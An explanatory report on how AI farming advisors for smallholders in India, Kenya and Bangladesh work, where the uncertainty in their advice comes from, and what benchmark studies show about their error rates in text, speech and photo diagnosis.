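# How an AI advisor should handle uncertainty when giving farming advice to smallholders

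## Who advises smallholder farmers, and how does an AI advisor work?

Smallholders are farmers who work a small area of land, usually under two hectares, mostly with family labour. The world has more than 570 million farms, and most are family farms of this size, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026). Every season these farmers have to work out when to plant, which seed to buy, what is eating the maize and whether a spray is worth its price. Governments, charities and companies have long sent people to advise them. In the last few years they have also begun to offer AI advisors, which are assistants built on large language models. A farmer asks a question by text, voice or photo and gets an answer in seconds, often in a local language.

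Many of the questions farmers ask have no certain answer, and AI advisors also make mistakes. Developers therefore have to decide what an advisor should do when it is unsure. It could answer anyway, ask for more detail, decline, give odds, defer to what nearby farmers know, or pass the question to a person. The right choice depends partly on who else the farmer could ask and partly on how the software arrives at an answer.

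### Extension services and their reach

An extension service brings advice to farmers through field staff called extension officers. The officers turn research findings into things a farmer can do, ideally after looking at the field. More than 100 countries run such services, according to *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026). The United States system, set up in 1914, links over 100 universities to officers in the counties. India has about 200,000 public officers, 731 agricultural science stations and a farmers' call centre. In Kenya, county governments employ the officers. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe et al., 2024) describes how officers there teach "lead farmers", who each pass on what they learn to 15 to 30 others.

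There are too few officers for the number of farmers. Pethe reports that India has one officer for about 1,150 farmers, while the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommends one for 750. Estimates for Kenya vary widely. A 2012 government document put the ratio at one to 1,000, while Singh and colleagues collected estimates of up to 5,000 farmers per officer, which is also Pethe's figure. By any of these estimates, Kenya falls well short of the one to 400 recommended there.

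Such ratios are uncertain because they depend on who counts as a farmer. With 200,000 officers, India's ratio of one officer to 1,150 farmers would imply 230 million farmers. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the government think tank NITI Aayog, uses a figure of just over 140 million, which would bring the ratio to about one to 700, within the recommended limit. The share of farms that officers reach is a better guide, and it is low. Pethe reports that government officers reach 10% of Indian farm households and are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare. Women, farmers in dry areas and farmers in remote places also get less advice. Neighbours and the shops that sell seed and chemicals fill some of the gap. About 42% of Indian farm households got technical advice from at least one source in the main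 season of 2019.

### From television to chatbots

Each new medium was a way to advise farmers despite the shortage of officers. Radio and television came first, and they reached the most people but gave the least detailed advice. Pethe remembers *Krishi Darshan*, a weekly programme on India's only television channel in the 1980s, as giving the same generic tips to the whole country.

Call centres let farmers speak to a person. India's Kisan Sarathi service routes farmers' calls to scientists who can see the caller's earlier questions. By June 2026 it had 29.5 million registered farmers and a network of 4,767 scientists, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. That is more than 6,000 farmers per scientist, so advisers were still in short supply.

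Singh and colleagues cite a Kenyan programme in which text message reminders raised sugarcane yields by 8%, at two US cents a message. The Press Information Bureau reported that forecasts of the 2025 monsoon's arrival were texted to 38.8 million farmers in India, and that between 31% and 52% of those surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation in response. Voice services gave advice to people who cannot read, and one was popular with Indian cotton farmers.

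Video had a different appeal because the person giving the advice could be a farmer from the next village. Digital Green, a nonprofit founded in 2008, built its work on filming local farmers and showing the films at village meetings. Singh and colleagues report that it cut the cost of getting one farmer to adopt one new practice from $35 to $3.50.

All these services either send out fixed content or need a person to answer. An AI advisor composes a new answer to each question without needing a person, which is why it can grow so fast. But the farmer is normally the first person to read or hear that answer, whereas an agronomist can check a video or text message before any farmer sees it.

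### How many farmers use AI advisors

Digital Green's FarmerChat is the best documented of the AI advisors. It had some 15,000 users in 2024 and, according to CGAP's *Beyond the Chat*, 125,000 by February 2025. Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports that by June 2026 more than 1.6 million farmers in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Brazil and Zimbabwe had received over 8 million answers in 16 languages. Sharma's *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India’s Farmers*, written for the Rockefeller Foundation, which supports the project, puts the number of questions at more than 10 million. Both figures average only five or six questions per farmer since the service began, so many farmers must have tried it a few times and stopped.

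Cost explains much of the growth. In-person advice can cost 3,300 rupees per farmer per year in India, compared with 33 rupees through FarmerChat, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* (ten lakh is one million).

India's government runs its own services. Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot in 11 languages, has answered more than 9.5 million questions, but these are about a cash payment scheme for farmers, not crops, according to a written reply in the Parliament of India. Bharat-VISTAAR gives crop advice, along with weather forecasts, market prices and help with government schemes. Tech Observer reported that it opened in February 2026 with a telephone number for farmers without smartphones. By July it had handled more than 7.2 million questions from just over 300,000 farmers, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre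 yet to assess impact* (2026). The same month, a minister told Parliament that the government had made no overall assessment of AI's effect on farming. In November the state of Telangana took steps to offer the service in Telugu, the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported.

Maharashtra's state version, MahaVISTAAR, has more than 3 million downloads, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). iSDA's Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp service, covers over 350,000 plots in seven African countries, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. These totals can't be used to rank the services because they variously count downloads, plots, questions and people, but they do show that AI advisors are past the pilot stage.

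### One question, from the farmer's phone and back

Every AI advisor is built around a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes answers by making these predictions, one fragment of a word at a time. This produces fluent prose on almost any subject, whether or not the training text contained the fact needed to answer the question. The result can be a hallucination, an invented statement presented as fact, such as a made-up fertiliser rate that looks exactly like a real one.

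The usual remedy is retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers collect documents they trust, such as crop manuals and government guidelines, and split them into short passages. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

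Collis and colleagues worked on the AIEP initiative, a programme funded by the Gates Foundation in which five groups built AI advisors for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. As an example, they follow one question through such a system. The rains are late, and a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, calls the service to ask in Swahili when she should plant.

Speech recognition software first turns her recording into Swahili text. Wind or a bad line can garble it, and the software is worse at recognizing farming words because everyday speech seldom includes them. Collis and colleagues found that the Hindi word "mushraum" (mushroom) was transcribed as the similar-sounding "machchharon", which was translated into English as "mosquitoes", and the answer had nothing to do with the question.

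Next, a translation program puts the Swahili into English, because most of the groups' systems did their main work in English. Spelling differences alone can cause errors at this step. Hindi speakers write the word for paddy as "dhaan" or "dhan", and two of the best translation programs translated some variants as "money".

The software then classifies the question, which it should label as a question about beans that needs a weather forecast. If it misses the need for a forecast, the farmer will hear the usual calendar date in a year when that date is wrong. Her question also leaves out details an extension officer would ask about, such as her soil and the variety of bean. Collis and colleagues list noticing missing information and asking the farmer for it among the things language models still need to do better.

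The advisor then requests a forecast from an outside weather service. The forecast may be wrong, or it may be accurate for the county but not for her hillside.

The system then searches its collection for advice on planting beans in Kenya. The groups drew on anything from dozens of sources to more than 100, and staff had to check them by hand for errors and outdated advice. The collection may lack the right passage, or the search may return one for another region. Sharma reports that the first version of Digital Green's app relied entirely on a chosen set of expert material and could not answer many of the farmers' questions. The current version draws on more kinds of sources and on models that Digital Green has trained further on local material.

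The language model then writes the answer using the forecast and the retrieved passages. Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent things, but the model can still misread a passage, combine two that do not belong together or fill a gap from its training. Collis and colleagues warn that retrieval "is not a full safety mechanism".

The system translates the English answer back into Swahili, which can lose a unit or an "only if", and speech software reads it aloud. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she stops talking. Telephone answers have to be short, so there is little room for qualifications, and she cannot look back over what she heard. Every extra check lengthens the wait, and the groups already struggled to get spoken replies under five seconds.

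Each program in this chain passes text to the next, so a mistake at one step can affect the later ones. Unless the builders arrange otherwise, the text doesn't show how uncertain the previous step was. In the mushroom case, the later steps received a clear question about mosquitoes. A language model could therefore be very good at judging its own knowledge and still confidently answer the wrong question.

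Not every service works this way. Newer language models can translate and answer in one step, and some take in speech directly, which leaves fewer places for a word to change. MahaVISTAAR shows farmers where its information came from. Rural Voice reports that FarmerChat users have been moving from typed questions to speech and photos. It also reports that Digital Green has local agronomists and vets regularly review the answers farmers receive and feed corrections back into the models. These corrections help farmers who ask later, but they come too late for someone who has already planted after getting a wrong answer.

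### What a wrong answer puts at risk

Digital Green says that 70% of its active users apply advice from FarmerChat within 30 days, so farmers will act on some of the wrong advice.

A farmer in the United States who gets a bad tip has other resources to rely on. Pethe lists federal crop insurance, detailed soil surveys, weather stations, a credit system built for agriculture, and certified advisers who can give a second opinion. If the farmer still follows the tip and the crop fails, insurance may pay for part of the loss and a loan can cover the next planting.

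The bean farmer in Embu probably has few of these. If she plants on the wrong date and the rain doesn't come, she loses the seed and the work, and she may not have the cash to replant in time. Some farmers already can't afford to follow good advice. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the AIEP services, half of those who had not acted on the advice said they could not get the supplies or could not afford to. Sharma describes an Indian potato grower, Saraswati Vishwakarma, who had to decide during a frost whether to protect her crop or wait. Her husband was away, and one cold night could have destroyed months of work and the income her family lived on.

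## Where does the uncertainty in farming advice come from?

When the bean farmer in Embu asks when to plant, the answer can be wrong for two different reasons. Nobody knows exactly how much rain will fall over the next two months, and the advisor doesn't know which variety of bean she has, although she could easily tell it.

Some uncertainty is in the world, such as the rain, a pest outbreak later in the season and the price of beans at harvest. The rest comes from gaps in the advisor's knowledge. The advisor may not know the crop variety, the soil or the cause of a symptom, since yellow leaves can come from a lack of nitrogen, waterlogged roots or a virus. Research on the farmer's question may also be missing or contradictory. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic.

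Some uncertainty comes from what the advisor doesn't know about the farm, and more information can reduce it. For example, a photo or the answer to a clarifying question may settle what is wrong with a leaf. Other uncertainty comes from events nobody can predict for sure, such as whether it will rain in May. Even an advisor that knew everything about the farm could at best give the farmer the right odds of rain.

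Forecasts can predict some of what looks like luck at planting time. Rosenzweig and Udry (2014), in *Forecasting Profitability*, found that Indian farmers changed how much they invested in response to the government's monsoon forecasts, and responded more where the forecasts had more skill. An advisor without a good forecast is therefore more uncertain about the rain than it has to be. Even with a good forecast, the remaining uncertainty is substantial and has a large effect on what farmers earn.

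### The same investment in different years

Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, estimated the return on money that farmers spend around planting, on work such as preparing fields and applying fertiliser, in the same places over several years. Farmers who spend more may also have better land, so they looked for changes in spending that had unrelated causes. In northern Ghana, a trial had offered rainfall insurance or cash to randomly chosen households, which led them to spend more. The data covered 1,352 households in 75 communities for three years. In India, they used the official monsoon forecast, which shifted farmers' spending in four villages between 2005 and 2011.

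In one typical cluster of Ghanaian villages, spending one more dollar raised a farmer's profit by 54 cents in one year, lowered it by $1.92 in the next and raised it by $2.48 in the third.

Some of that swing is measurement noise. Rosenzweig and Udry calculated that chance in which farmers were sampled accounted for about half the variance in their Ghanaian estimates. After one standard correction, the three returns became 32%, minus 112% and 146%, still ranging from a heavy loss to a large profit. Returns also varied about twice as much from year to year within a cluster as average returns did between clusters.

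They then tested how far a study of a single season can be trusted by simulating farmers' returns in different years, using 26 years of rainfall records from an Indian village and 65 years from a Ghanaian weather station. In both places, a single year's return had only a 4% chance of falling within 30 percentage points of the long-run average and a 6% chance of falling within 50.

Those percentages probably overstate the problem. In the Indian villages, the estimated return in a year of average rain was above 600%, so a band of 30 points is very narrow. In Ghana, the simulated returns were much more spread out than those Rosenzweig and Udry measured directly, which had a standard deviation of about 150 points. If returns follow a bell curve with the measured spread, roughly one single-season estimate in six would fall within 30 points of the average. A single season would still be a poor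 guide for a farmer. Returns also vary with crop prices. With rainfall held constant, they were 50% to 70% higher in the year with the best prices than in the year with the worst.

An AI advisor that relies on retrieval can mislead a farmer without hallucinating. It may repeat a trial report's correct finding that a practice returned 54%, but that figure describes a past season.

### The same investment on different farms

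Returns also differ between farms in the same year. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2009) examined why many Kenyan farmers didn't plant hybrid maize, even though research station trials showed that hybrid seed and fertilizer raised yields by 40% to 100%. Ignorance was an unlikely reason, because about 90% of the households had planted hybrid at some point, and on average they had first done so 19 years earlier.

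Suri followed about 1,200 households across maize-growing Kenya, mainly comparing 1997 with 2004, and estimated returns to hybrid maize seed separately for farmers with different histories of using it. The average return was 60%, before counting the trouble and cost of getting the seed. Some farmers stood to gain as much as 150%, while many would have gained nothing or lost. At least 30% of households switched into or out of hybrid, and their net benefit was about zero. The farmers with the highest potential returns didn't plant hybrid, which Suri attributed to their distance from shops that sold seed and fertiliser.

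The estimate for that last group is the least certain, because it concerns a crop they weren't growing. Suzuki (2024), in *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption*, tested Suri's method on simulated data. When more productive farmers were also more likely to choose the new seed, the method gave badly biased estimates of the returns for farmers who always or never used it. It worked for farmers who switched, because it could compare their harvests with and without the seed. So the 150% figure deserves caution, but the finding that a large group gained little from a seed with a good average return is better supported.

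Soil explains part of these differences. *Non-Labor Input Quality and Small Farms in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Michelson, Gourlay and Wollburg, 2022), a review of research on fertiliser and pesticides, cites a study from western Kenya in which fertiliser was profitable on average but lost money for about a third of the farmers, whose soils were too degraded to respond. In Tanzania, another team found good returns only where farmers also corrected a sulphur shortage.

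Unlike the rain, a plot's soil and its distance from a shop stay much the same from season to season, so better information could reduce an advisor's uncertainty about them. But that information often doesn't exist in a form the advisor can use. Michelson and colleagues note that many African countries still set one fertiliser recommendation for a whole region. They also cite an experiment in Kenya in which fertiliser gave an average return of 36% over a season, while the full package that the government recommended was not profitable on average. An advisor that accurately passes on the official rate could therefore be giving the less profitable advice.

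In the Indian villages, Rosenzweig and Udry found that the effect of rainfall on returns depended on the type and depth of the soil. An advisor that doesn't know the soil therefore can't correctly estimate how rainfall is likely to affect a farmer's returns.

### What is in the bag

A recommendation also assumes that the farmer's seed and fertiliser match their labels. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, sent shoppers posing as ordinary customers to 129 randomly chosen shops in Uganda. The shoppers bought 369 samples of urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, which should be 46% nitrogen by weight. The samples averaged 31.8%, and price did not indicate quality.

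Researchers could not measure the quality of the hybrid seed with a laboratory test, so they inferred it from harvests. They grew seed from 30 shops next to genuine hybrid seed and farmers' ordinary seed, on 450 small plots at five research stations. The shop seed yielded about as much as a mixture containing less than half genuine hybrid would. A smallholder's average return was close to zero with seed and fertiliser of the quality on sale, but would have been over 80% with genuine products.

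By contrast, *Misperceived quality* (Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2020) found that fertiliser sold in an important farming region of Tanzania met industry standards. Only two of 300 urea samples failed, according to the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture, which had a researcher on the team. Farmers still believed that sellers adulterated the fertiliser, and would pay less for it unless someone had verified its quality.

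The two countries may differ, but there is good reason to think the Ugandan urea result is wrong. In their 2022 review, Michelson and colleagues call it an outlier among the published studies. The International Fertilizer Development Center, which tests fertiliser across Africa, suspects a laboratory error because its own work in Uganda found no sign of fillers. Nitrogen tests are sometimes wrong. Another team sent 115 urea samples to a Ugandan laboratory, which reported between 20% and 70% nitrogen, although pure urea cannot contain more than about 46%. An American laboratory found 46% in nearly all of them.

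One good point in favour of Bold and colleagues' urea finding is that urea bought directly from a wholesaler tested at 46% nitrogen. But their plots can't settle the dispute because they used genuine urea that the researchers had diluted with sand themselves, so the finding rests on laboratory tests alone. Their seed finding has support beyond the laboratory, and the dispute over nitrogen tests doesn't undermine it. Other fertilisers have more problems than urea. In Tanzania, 15% of diammonium phosphate samples and 63% of calcium ammonium nitrate samples fell short of the standard, though the average shortfalls were only 7% and 6%.

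An AI advisor with both sets of papers in its collection could tell a Tanzanian farmer to distrust good urea, or a Ugandan farmer to trust doubtful seed, depending on which passage its search returned. Looking at the fertiliser wouldn't help much. IITA reports that a quarter of the Tanzanian samples looked degraded, but the samples' appearance had no significant link to their nutrient content. A laboratory test would settle the question, but in East Africa in 2021 it cost $27 to $60 a sample, which is too much for someone buying a bag or two.

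Farmers also can't easily tell from their own harvests whether fertiliser has been diluted. Bold and colleagues used their trial results to model farmers who try fertiliser on a small plot each season and update their opinion of it. Yields varied so much for other reasons that, at almost every level of dilution the team had measured, most of these farmers still couldn't be confident after several seasons that the product was bad. Unpredictable yields therefore also make it harder to reduce the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

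### Why a family might refuse a good bet

The following example is invented, but its structure is common. Fertiliser for a small maize plot costs $60. In a good year, which has a chance of 0.5, it adds maize worth $150. In a middling year (0.3) it adds $80, and in a dry year (0.2) only $10. The average value of the extra maize is

0.5 × $150 + 0.3 × $80 + 0.2 × $10 = $101,

so the expected gain is $101 − $60 = $41. That is a return of 68% in one season, which few other investments can match. But in one year out of five the farmer loses $50.

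Now suppose the family has $40 in savings and would have to borrow $20, interest-free, to buy the full dose. They could instead buy half a dose for $30, assuming this adds half as much maize. Here is what they would have left after the harvest, counting only their savings, the fertiliser and the extra maize.

| Choice | Good year (0.5) | Middling year (0.3) | Dry year (0.2) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
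| No fertiliser | $40 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Half dose | $85 | $50 | $15 | $20.50 |
| Full dose | $130 | $60 | −$10 | $41 |

The rest of the field also does badly in the dry year. Say the family then has to buy $15 of grain to eat until the next harvest. They can afford it if they bought no fertiliser, but with the full dose they have no savings, a $10 debt and no money for grain, so they might sell a goat, take a child out of school or eat less. Refusing the full dose is sensible for them, even if they believe every number in the table.

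A farmer with $1,000 in the bank should probably buy the fertiliser. She can absorb a $50 loss and buy again next year, and over many seasons her gains will come close to the average. The chance of at least one dry year over five years is about 67%, so anyone who uses fertiliser regularly has to be able to survive one. If a dry first season ruins a family, they miss the later good years that bring the average up.

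In economic terms, each extra dollar matters less the more a household has. Losing $50 therefore hurts a poor family more than gaining $50 helps it, and the choice depends on the whole range of outcomes. In one common version of this idea, every doubling of savings is equally valuable. By that rule, the half dose is worth as much to this family as having $51 for certain, which is better than keeping their $40. The full dose is ruled out because it could leave them in debt.

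The half dose cuts the expected gain in half, but it also reduces the worst loss from $50 to $25. The family needs no loan and can still just buy its grain after a dry year. The trade-off may be better in practice, because the first kilograms of fertiliser often add more maize than the last. If half the dose gave 60% of the extra maize, the expected gain would be about $31, three quarters of the gain from the full dose, and the worst loss would be $24.

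Risk seems to hold real farmers back. Rosenzweig and Udry report that in the Ghanaian trial, rainfall insurance raised farmers' spending on their crops by $266 from about $2,058, an increase of about 13%, although the margin of error is wide. The insurance had this effect just by paying out when the rains were poor, without improving farmers' knowledge or soil. Suri cites similar evidence from Ethiopia, where the danger of a very poor harvest could account for farmers' low use of fertiliser.

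### What a single figure leaves out

Suppose an AI advisor tells the family that fertiliser will earn them $41. That figure is the average of three possible results: a gain of $90, a gain of $20 and a loss of $50. It hides the loss, which should worry them most. Advice that gives only a rate, such as one bag of urea per plot, hides even more because it doesn't mention money or risk.

A single figure also leaves out what the advisor doesn't know. The $41 is based on good fertiliser and soil that responds to it. If the urea were as weak as the Ugandan samples appeared to be, and the extra maize fell in proportion, the expected gain would shrink to about $10. On a degraded plot where fertiliser does half as much, the family would lose $9.50 in an average year. Asking about the plot or testing the soil could reveal this in advance, and the right advice would then be not to buy the fertiliser.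 On a good plot, the risk of a dry year remains however much the advisor learns, so it helps to tell the family how often dry years come and how much they would lose in one.

Single-figure advice persists because the sources give single figures and because it is short, which matters over the telephone. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, note that extension services in sub-Saharan Africa rarely tell farmers how much returns vary. They are running a trial with 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria. One group uses a chatbot that gives a recommended fertiliser package, a rainfall forecast and single estimates of returns. The other groups' chatbot also gives the range of possible outcomes. The trial runs until the end of 2027 and has no results yet.

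## How often are AI advisors wrong, and about what?

An AI advisor can mislead a farmer with an accurate average, and it can also give wrong advice. How often its advice is wrong depends on the question, the model and what the testers count as a mistake. In a 2026 test in Bangladesh, models gave invented chemical details in 4% to 7% of their answers to treatment questions, even when the testers supplied the correct passage. The best model gave the full official recommendation only 54% of the time.

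Early tests were small. In one, published in *Nature Food* in 2023, Tzachor and colleagues asked ChatGPT for technical advice for cassava farmers in Nigeria. The shortcomings they found led them to propose that human experts stay involved in designing such tools. The models tested then are now out of date, and later tests are larger and show more clearly which mistakes to expect.

### Checking chemicals and doses against official sources

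In *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) built a set of nearly 86,000 Bengali questions from 284 official farming publications. About 11,000 of them ask how to treat a crop, for example what to spray on rice that has blast, a fungal disease. The researchers copied each reference answer word for word from a publication. They also listed by hand every chemical the passage recommended, with its dose, and compiled a dictionary of 210 alternative names so that "urea" and its Bengali spelling would count as the same chemical.

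Software then finds the chemicals in a model's answer, standardises their names and compares them with the list. An answer is correct only if the chemical, the dose and the unit all match. An answer with details that aren't on the list counts as a hallucination, and one that leaves out what the list contains counts as an omission. In one example, the official advice for rice blast was 2 grams of the fungicide mancozeb per litre of water. A model recommended 5 grams of carbendazim, a different fungicide, so its answer counted as a hallucination.

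Reza and colleagues tested six models on up to 346 treatment questions, both in a closed-book test, where the model answers from memory, and in an oracle test, where it also gets the correct passage. The last model in the table is a small one they trained further on their own questions.

| Model | Correct, closed-book | Invented details, closed-book | Correct, oracle | Invented details, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
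| Gemini 2.5 FL | 44% | 16% | 52% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39% | 10% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 9% | 50% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 2% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 2% | 31% | 5% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 36% | 9% | 35% | 6% |

With the passage, the three largest models gave more correct answers and invented fewer details. Qwen and Llama invented more. Without it, they seldom recommended a specific treatment, so they had few chances to make one up. A model can therefore have a low rate of invented details because it recommends few specific treatments.

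Gemma's 4% amounts to 14 answers, so the difference between the best and worst models in the last column could be chance.

The share of correct answers probably understates how good the advice was. A model is marked wrong if it gives the active ingredient when the official text gives a product name. After a second round of training, the team's own model saw its closed-book score fall from 36% to zero, although it named the right chemicals about as often as before. Many of the "omissions" may therefore be sound advice that the software didn't recognise.

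The hallucination rate may instead be an underestimate. In a separate count, Reza and colleagues looked only at which chemicals each model named. When Gemma was given the passage, an average of 59% of the chemicals it named were on the official list for that question. The other 41% are hard to reconcile with a finding that only 4% of answers contained inventions. The way the average treats questions that need no chemical may explain part of the gap, but 4% to 7% looks more like a minimum than a best estimate.

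Models also had trouble reading tables, which many official publications use to present fertiliser rates. With the correct table supplied, GPT-OSS gave exactly the right entry for 45% of questions and Gemini for 35%. From memory, no model got more than 3% right.

### Farmers' own questions

The researchers wrote the treatment questions from the publications, so the questions match the answers more closely than a farmer's would. To test models on real questions, Reza and colleagues collected 1,000 from Facebook groups, a farming website and interviews with farmers in two districts. They tested the models on 350 of these without supplying any passage, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the official text. Gemini scored highest at 0.22, Gemma scored 0.14 and GPT-OSS scored almost zero.

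A short, correct reply in everyday Bengali may share few words with the official text, which is an extract from a manual, so Gemini didn't necessarily get four out of five questions wrong. The team also found that 38% of Gemini's answers and 41% of their own model's contained numbers that the official text didn't support. Some of those numbers are surely wrong, but others may come from different but sound guidance.

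The official answers are also less certain for these questions. One author chose the matching passage for each question. An extension officer checked 69 of the matches and agreed with all of them, but nobody rechecked the rest. The test shows that models often give farmers figures that the Bangladeshi publications don't support, but not how many of those figures would damage a crop.

### Counting facts one at a time

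Digital Green developed a more detailed way to score whole answers, called DG-EVAL. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which started from questions that farmers had asked FarmerChat. Four experts corrected the answers for conditions in Bihar, and a language model then split each corrected answer into single facts. For example, if an answer told rice growers to check that the soil is moist and then apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, the model would split it into five facts: the amount, the split, the two dates and the moist soil. The corrected answers contained about nine facts on average.

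The AI advisor's answer goes through the same process, and software matches the two lists by meaning, so that "three weeks" matches "21 days". Recall is the share of the expert's facts that appear in the AI's answer. Precision is the share of the AI's facts that appear in the expert's. If the expert gives nine facts, the AI gives five, and three match, recall is 3/9, or 33%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%.

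On 1,197 test questions, GPT-4o Mini had a recall of 26.2% and a precision of 64.3%. Fine-tuning (further training) on expert-checked facts from other questions raised its recall to 50.3% but lowered its precision to 53.3%. For an answer of average length, the model went from covering about two and a half of the expert's nine facts to about four and a half. The larger GPT-4o improved by a similar amount.

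A precision of 53% means that 47% of the model's statements didn't match the expert's, not that they were false. An unmatched statement may be true but unnecessary, or a reasonable alternative that the expert didn't mention. Singh and colleagues accept the lower precision because they think leaving out a safety precaution or a dose is riskier than adding something slightly inaccurate. Whether that holds depends on what the model adds. An extra tip about weeding does little damage, but an extra pesticide could cost money or burn the crop.

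They therefore also looked for contradictions, where the AI's answer conflicts with the expert's on a number or on whether to do something. An example is advice to use 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water when the expert says 0.5 ml. They found about six contradictions in the original model's answers to 200 pesticide questions, and about three after fine-tuning and after adding a second model that rewrote the facts as a friendly reply with safety advice.

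These numbers are too small to show that the changes made the advice safer, since chance could easily produce three rather than six. No version gave more than two doses that were over twice the recommended amount. But with two serious errors in 200 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%. The check also can't detect false statements about things the expert's answer didn't cover.

All these models answered without retrieval, and the study had no retrieval system to compare them with, so FarmerChat as farmers use it may do better or worse.

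### Why overall ratings look better

When experts judge whole answers, AI advisors usually do well. In the AIEP initiative, Collis and colleagues compiled 114 questions, some written by agronomists and others taken from nearly 29,000 user questions. Agronomists in Kenya and India rated the models' answers on correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and whether a farmer could act on them. They gave every model high marks, and the differences between models were not statistically significant.

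Such ratings can miss errors that checking each fact would catch, because an answer can be clear, friendly and mostly right but still contain a wrong number. In the Bangladeshi test, GPT-4o Mini rated Gemini's closed-book answers to general questions 4.96 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. The researchers separately found that 37% of those answers contained numbers that the official text didn't support. Reza and colleagues also didn't compare GPT-4o Mini's ratings with a person's, so the ratings may have been too high.

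Retrieval also makes answers score much higher, but the score may measure something other than correctness. *WP4 — AI for Local-Language Farm Advisory* (Gupta, 2025) describes a small prototype at Wageningen University in which retrieval raised the score for how well documents supported the answers from 1.4 to 4.1 out of 5. An answer can match its source closely and still be wrong if the source is outdated or concerns another region.

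Error rates are hard to measure partly because many farming questions have no single right answer. Collis and colleagues found it hard to write challenging questions with one correct answer, since the best advice depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied and what she can afford. Tests also use different questions and standards, and Kpodo and colleagues warn in *Beyond the model* that this makes results hard to compare across countries and crops. The 54% from Bangladesh and the 50.3% from Bihar, for instance, measure different things.

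### Mistakes made before the model answers

The tests so far used written questions, but many farmers ask theirs aloud, and speech recognition adds errors. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026), the three best-ranked systems for each language had word error rates of 17% to 26% in Hindi, 33% to 39% in Telugu and 35% to 38% in Odia.

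Many of these errors don't matter, because the model can guess a small missing word from the rest of the sentence. The harmful errors occur when the software replaces a farming word with a common word that sounds like it. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) lists the most frequent cases in Hindi recordings. The word for medicine or pesticide became "claim" 335 times, fertiliser became "food" 194 times and seed became "in-between" 153 times. In 88 cases "to transplant" became "to stop", which could reverse the meaning of a question about rice seedlings. The other study found the word for "acre" transcribed as "one". These counts don't show how many farmers got a wrong answer, since the model may sometimes have worked out the right word.

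Even good speech recognition can produce text that translation software handles badly. Collis and colleagues describe how Digital Green and its partners recorded more than 500 farmers to build speech recognition for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. The system became the best available for Gikuyu, but the results were much worse after translation software turned the text into English. One likely reason is that different programs write the accent marks on Gikuyu vowels differently. A Gikuyu speaker can work out what the text says, but the translation software produced very different sentences depending on the marks.

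Retrieval can also supply the wrong passage, an error the oracle tests can't detect because they always supply the right one. In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of Bangladeshi guidance using 400 vague or colloquial questions about crop diseases. For 146 of them (36.5%), at least one of the top five passages was about a different crop. Adding the correct crop to the search only reduced this to 121. After the team filtered out passages about other crops, the software found no more mismatches. But when they checked 30 of the results by hand, four still contained a crop missing from the filter's list, such as carrot or sweet potato. A model may ignore a passage about the wrong crop, but if it doesn't, the farmer could get a dose meant for a different crop.

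### Diagnosing disease from a photo

Photos avoid some of the problems of language, but a model then has to recognise the disease. *MACE* (Roy, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest tests, used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current Anthropic model but not the company's strongest. The model was given photos of ten crops, a list of possible diseases for each crop and notes on the symptoms, and it chose the right disease for 42.8% of the photos. Accuracy rose to 62.2% when it was also given written descriptions of four similar cases with the correct diagnosis.

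Accuracy improved less, from 50.7% to 57.0%, on photos from collections that had not supplied any of the examples. The examples helped when at least one showed the right disease, but when none did, the model was usually less accurate than it was without examples. With the examples, the model correctly diagnosed 84% of the potato photos but only 45% of the corn and 34% of the tomato photos. It got 20% right on corn photos from the separate collection.

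*SAGE* (2026), an earlier test by some of the same authors, got better results for tomatoes. A Claude Sonnet model that could look at symptom notes and up to eight reference photos correctly diagnosed 76% of 88 photos. One reason to be cautious about such results is that a reference photo may be nearly identical to the test photo, so the model can match pictures without recognising the disease. Roy and colleagues removed near-copies for this reason.

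Neither test shows how often a farmer's own photo would get the right diagnosis. Both used a photo collection that excluded pictures that didn't match the textbook symptoms, so a blurred picture or an early infection may be harder to diagnose. The models also chose from a list of possible diseases. But a farmer can send a second photo or describe how the disease spread, which might help.

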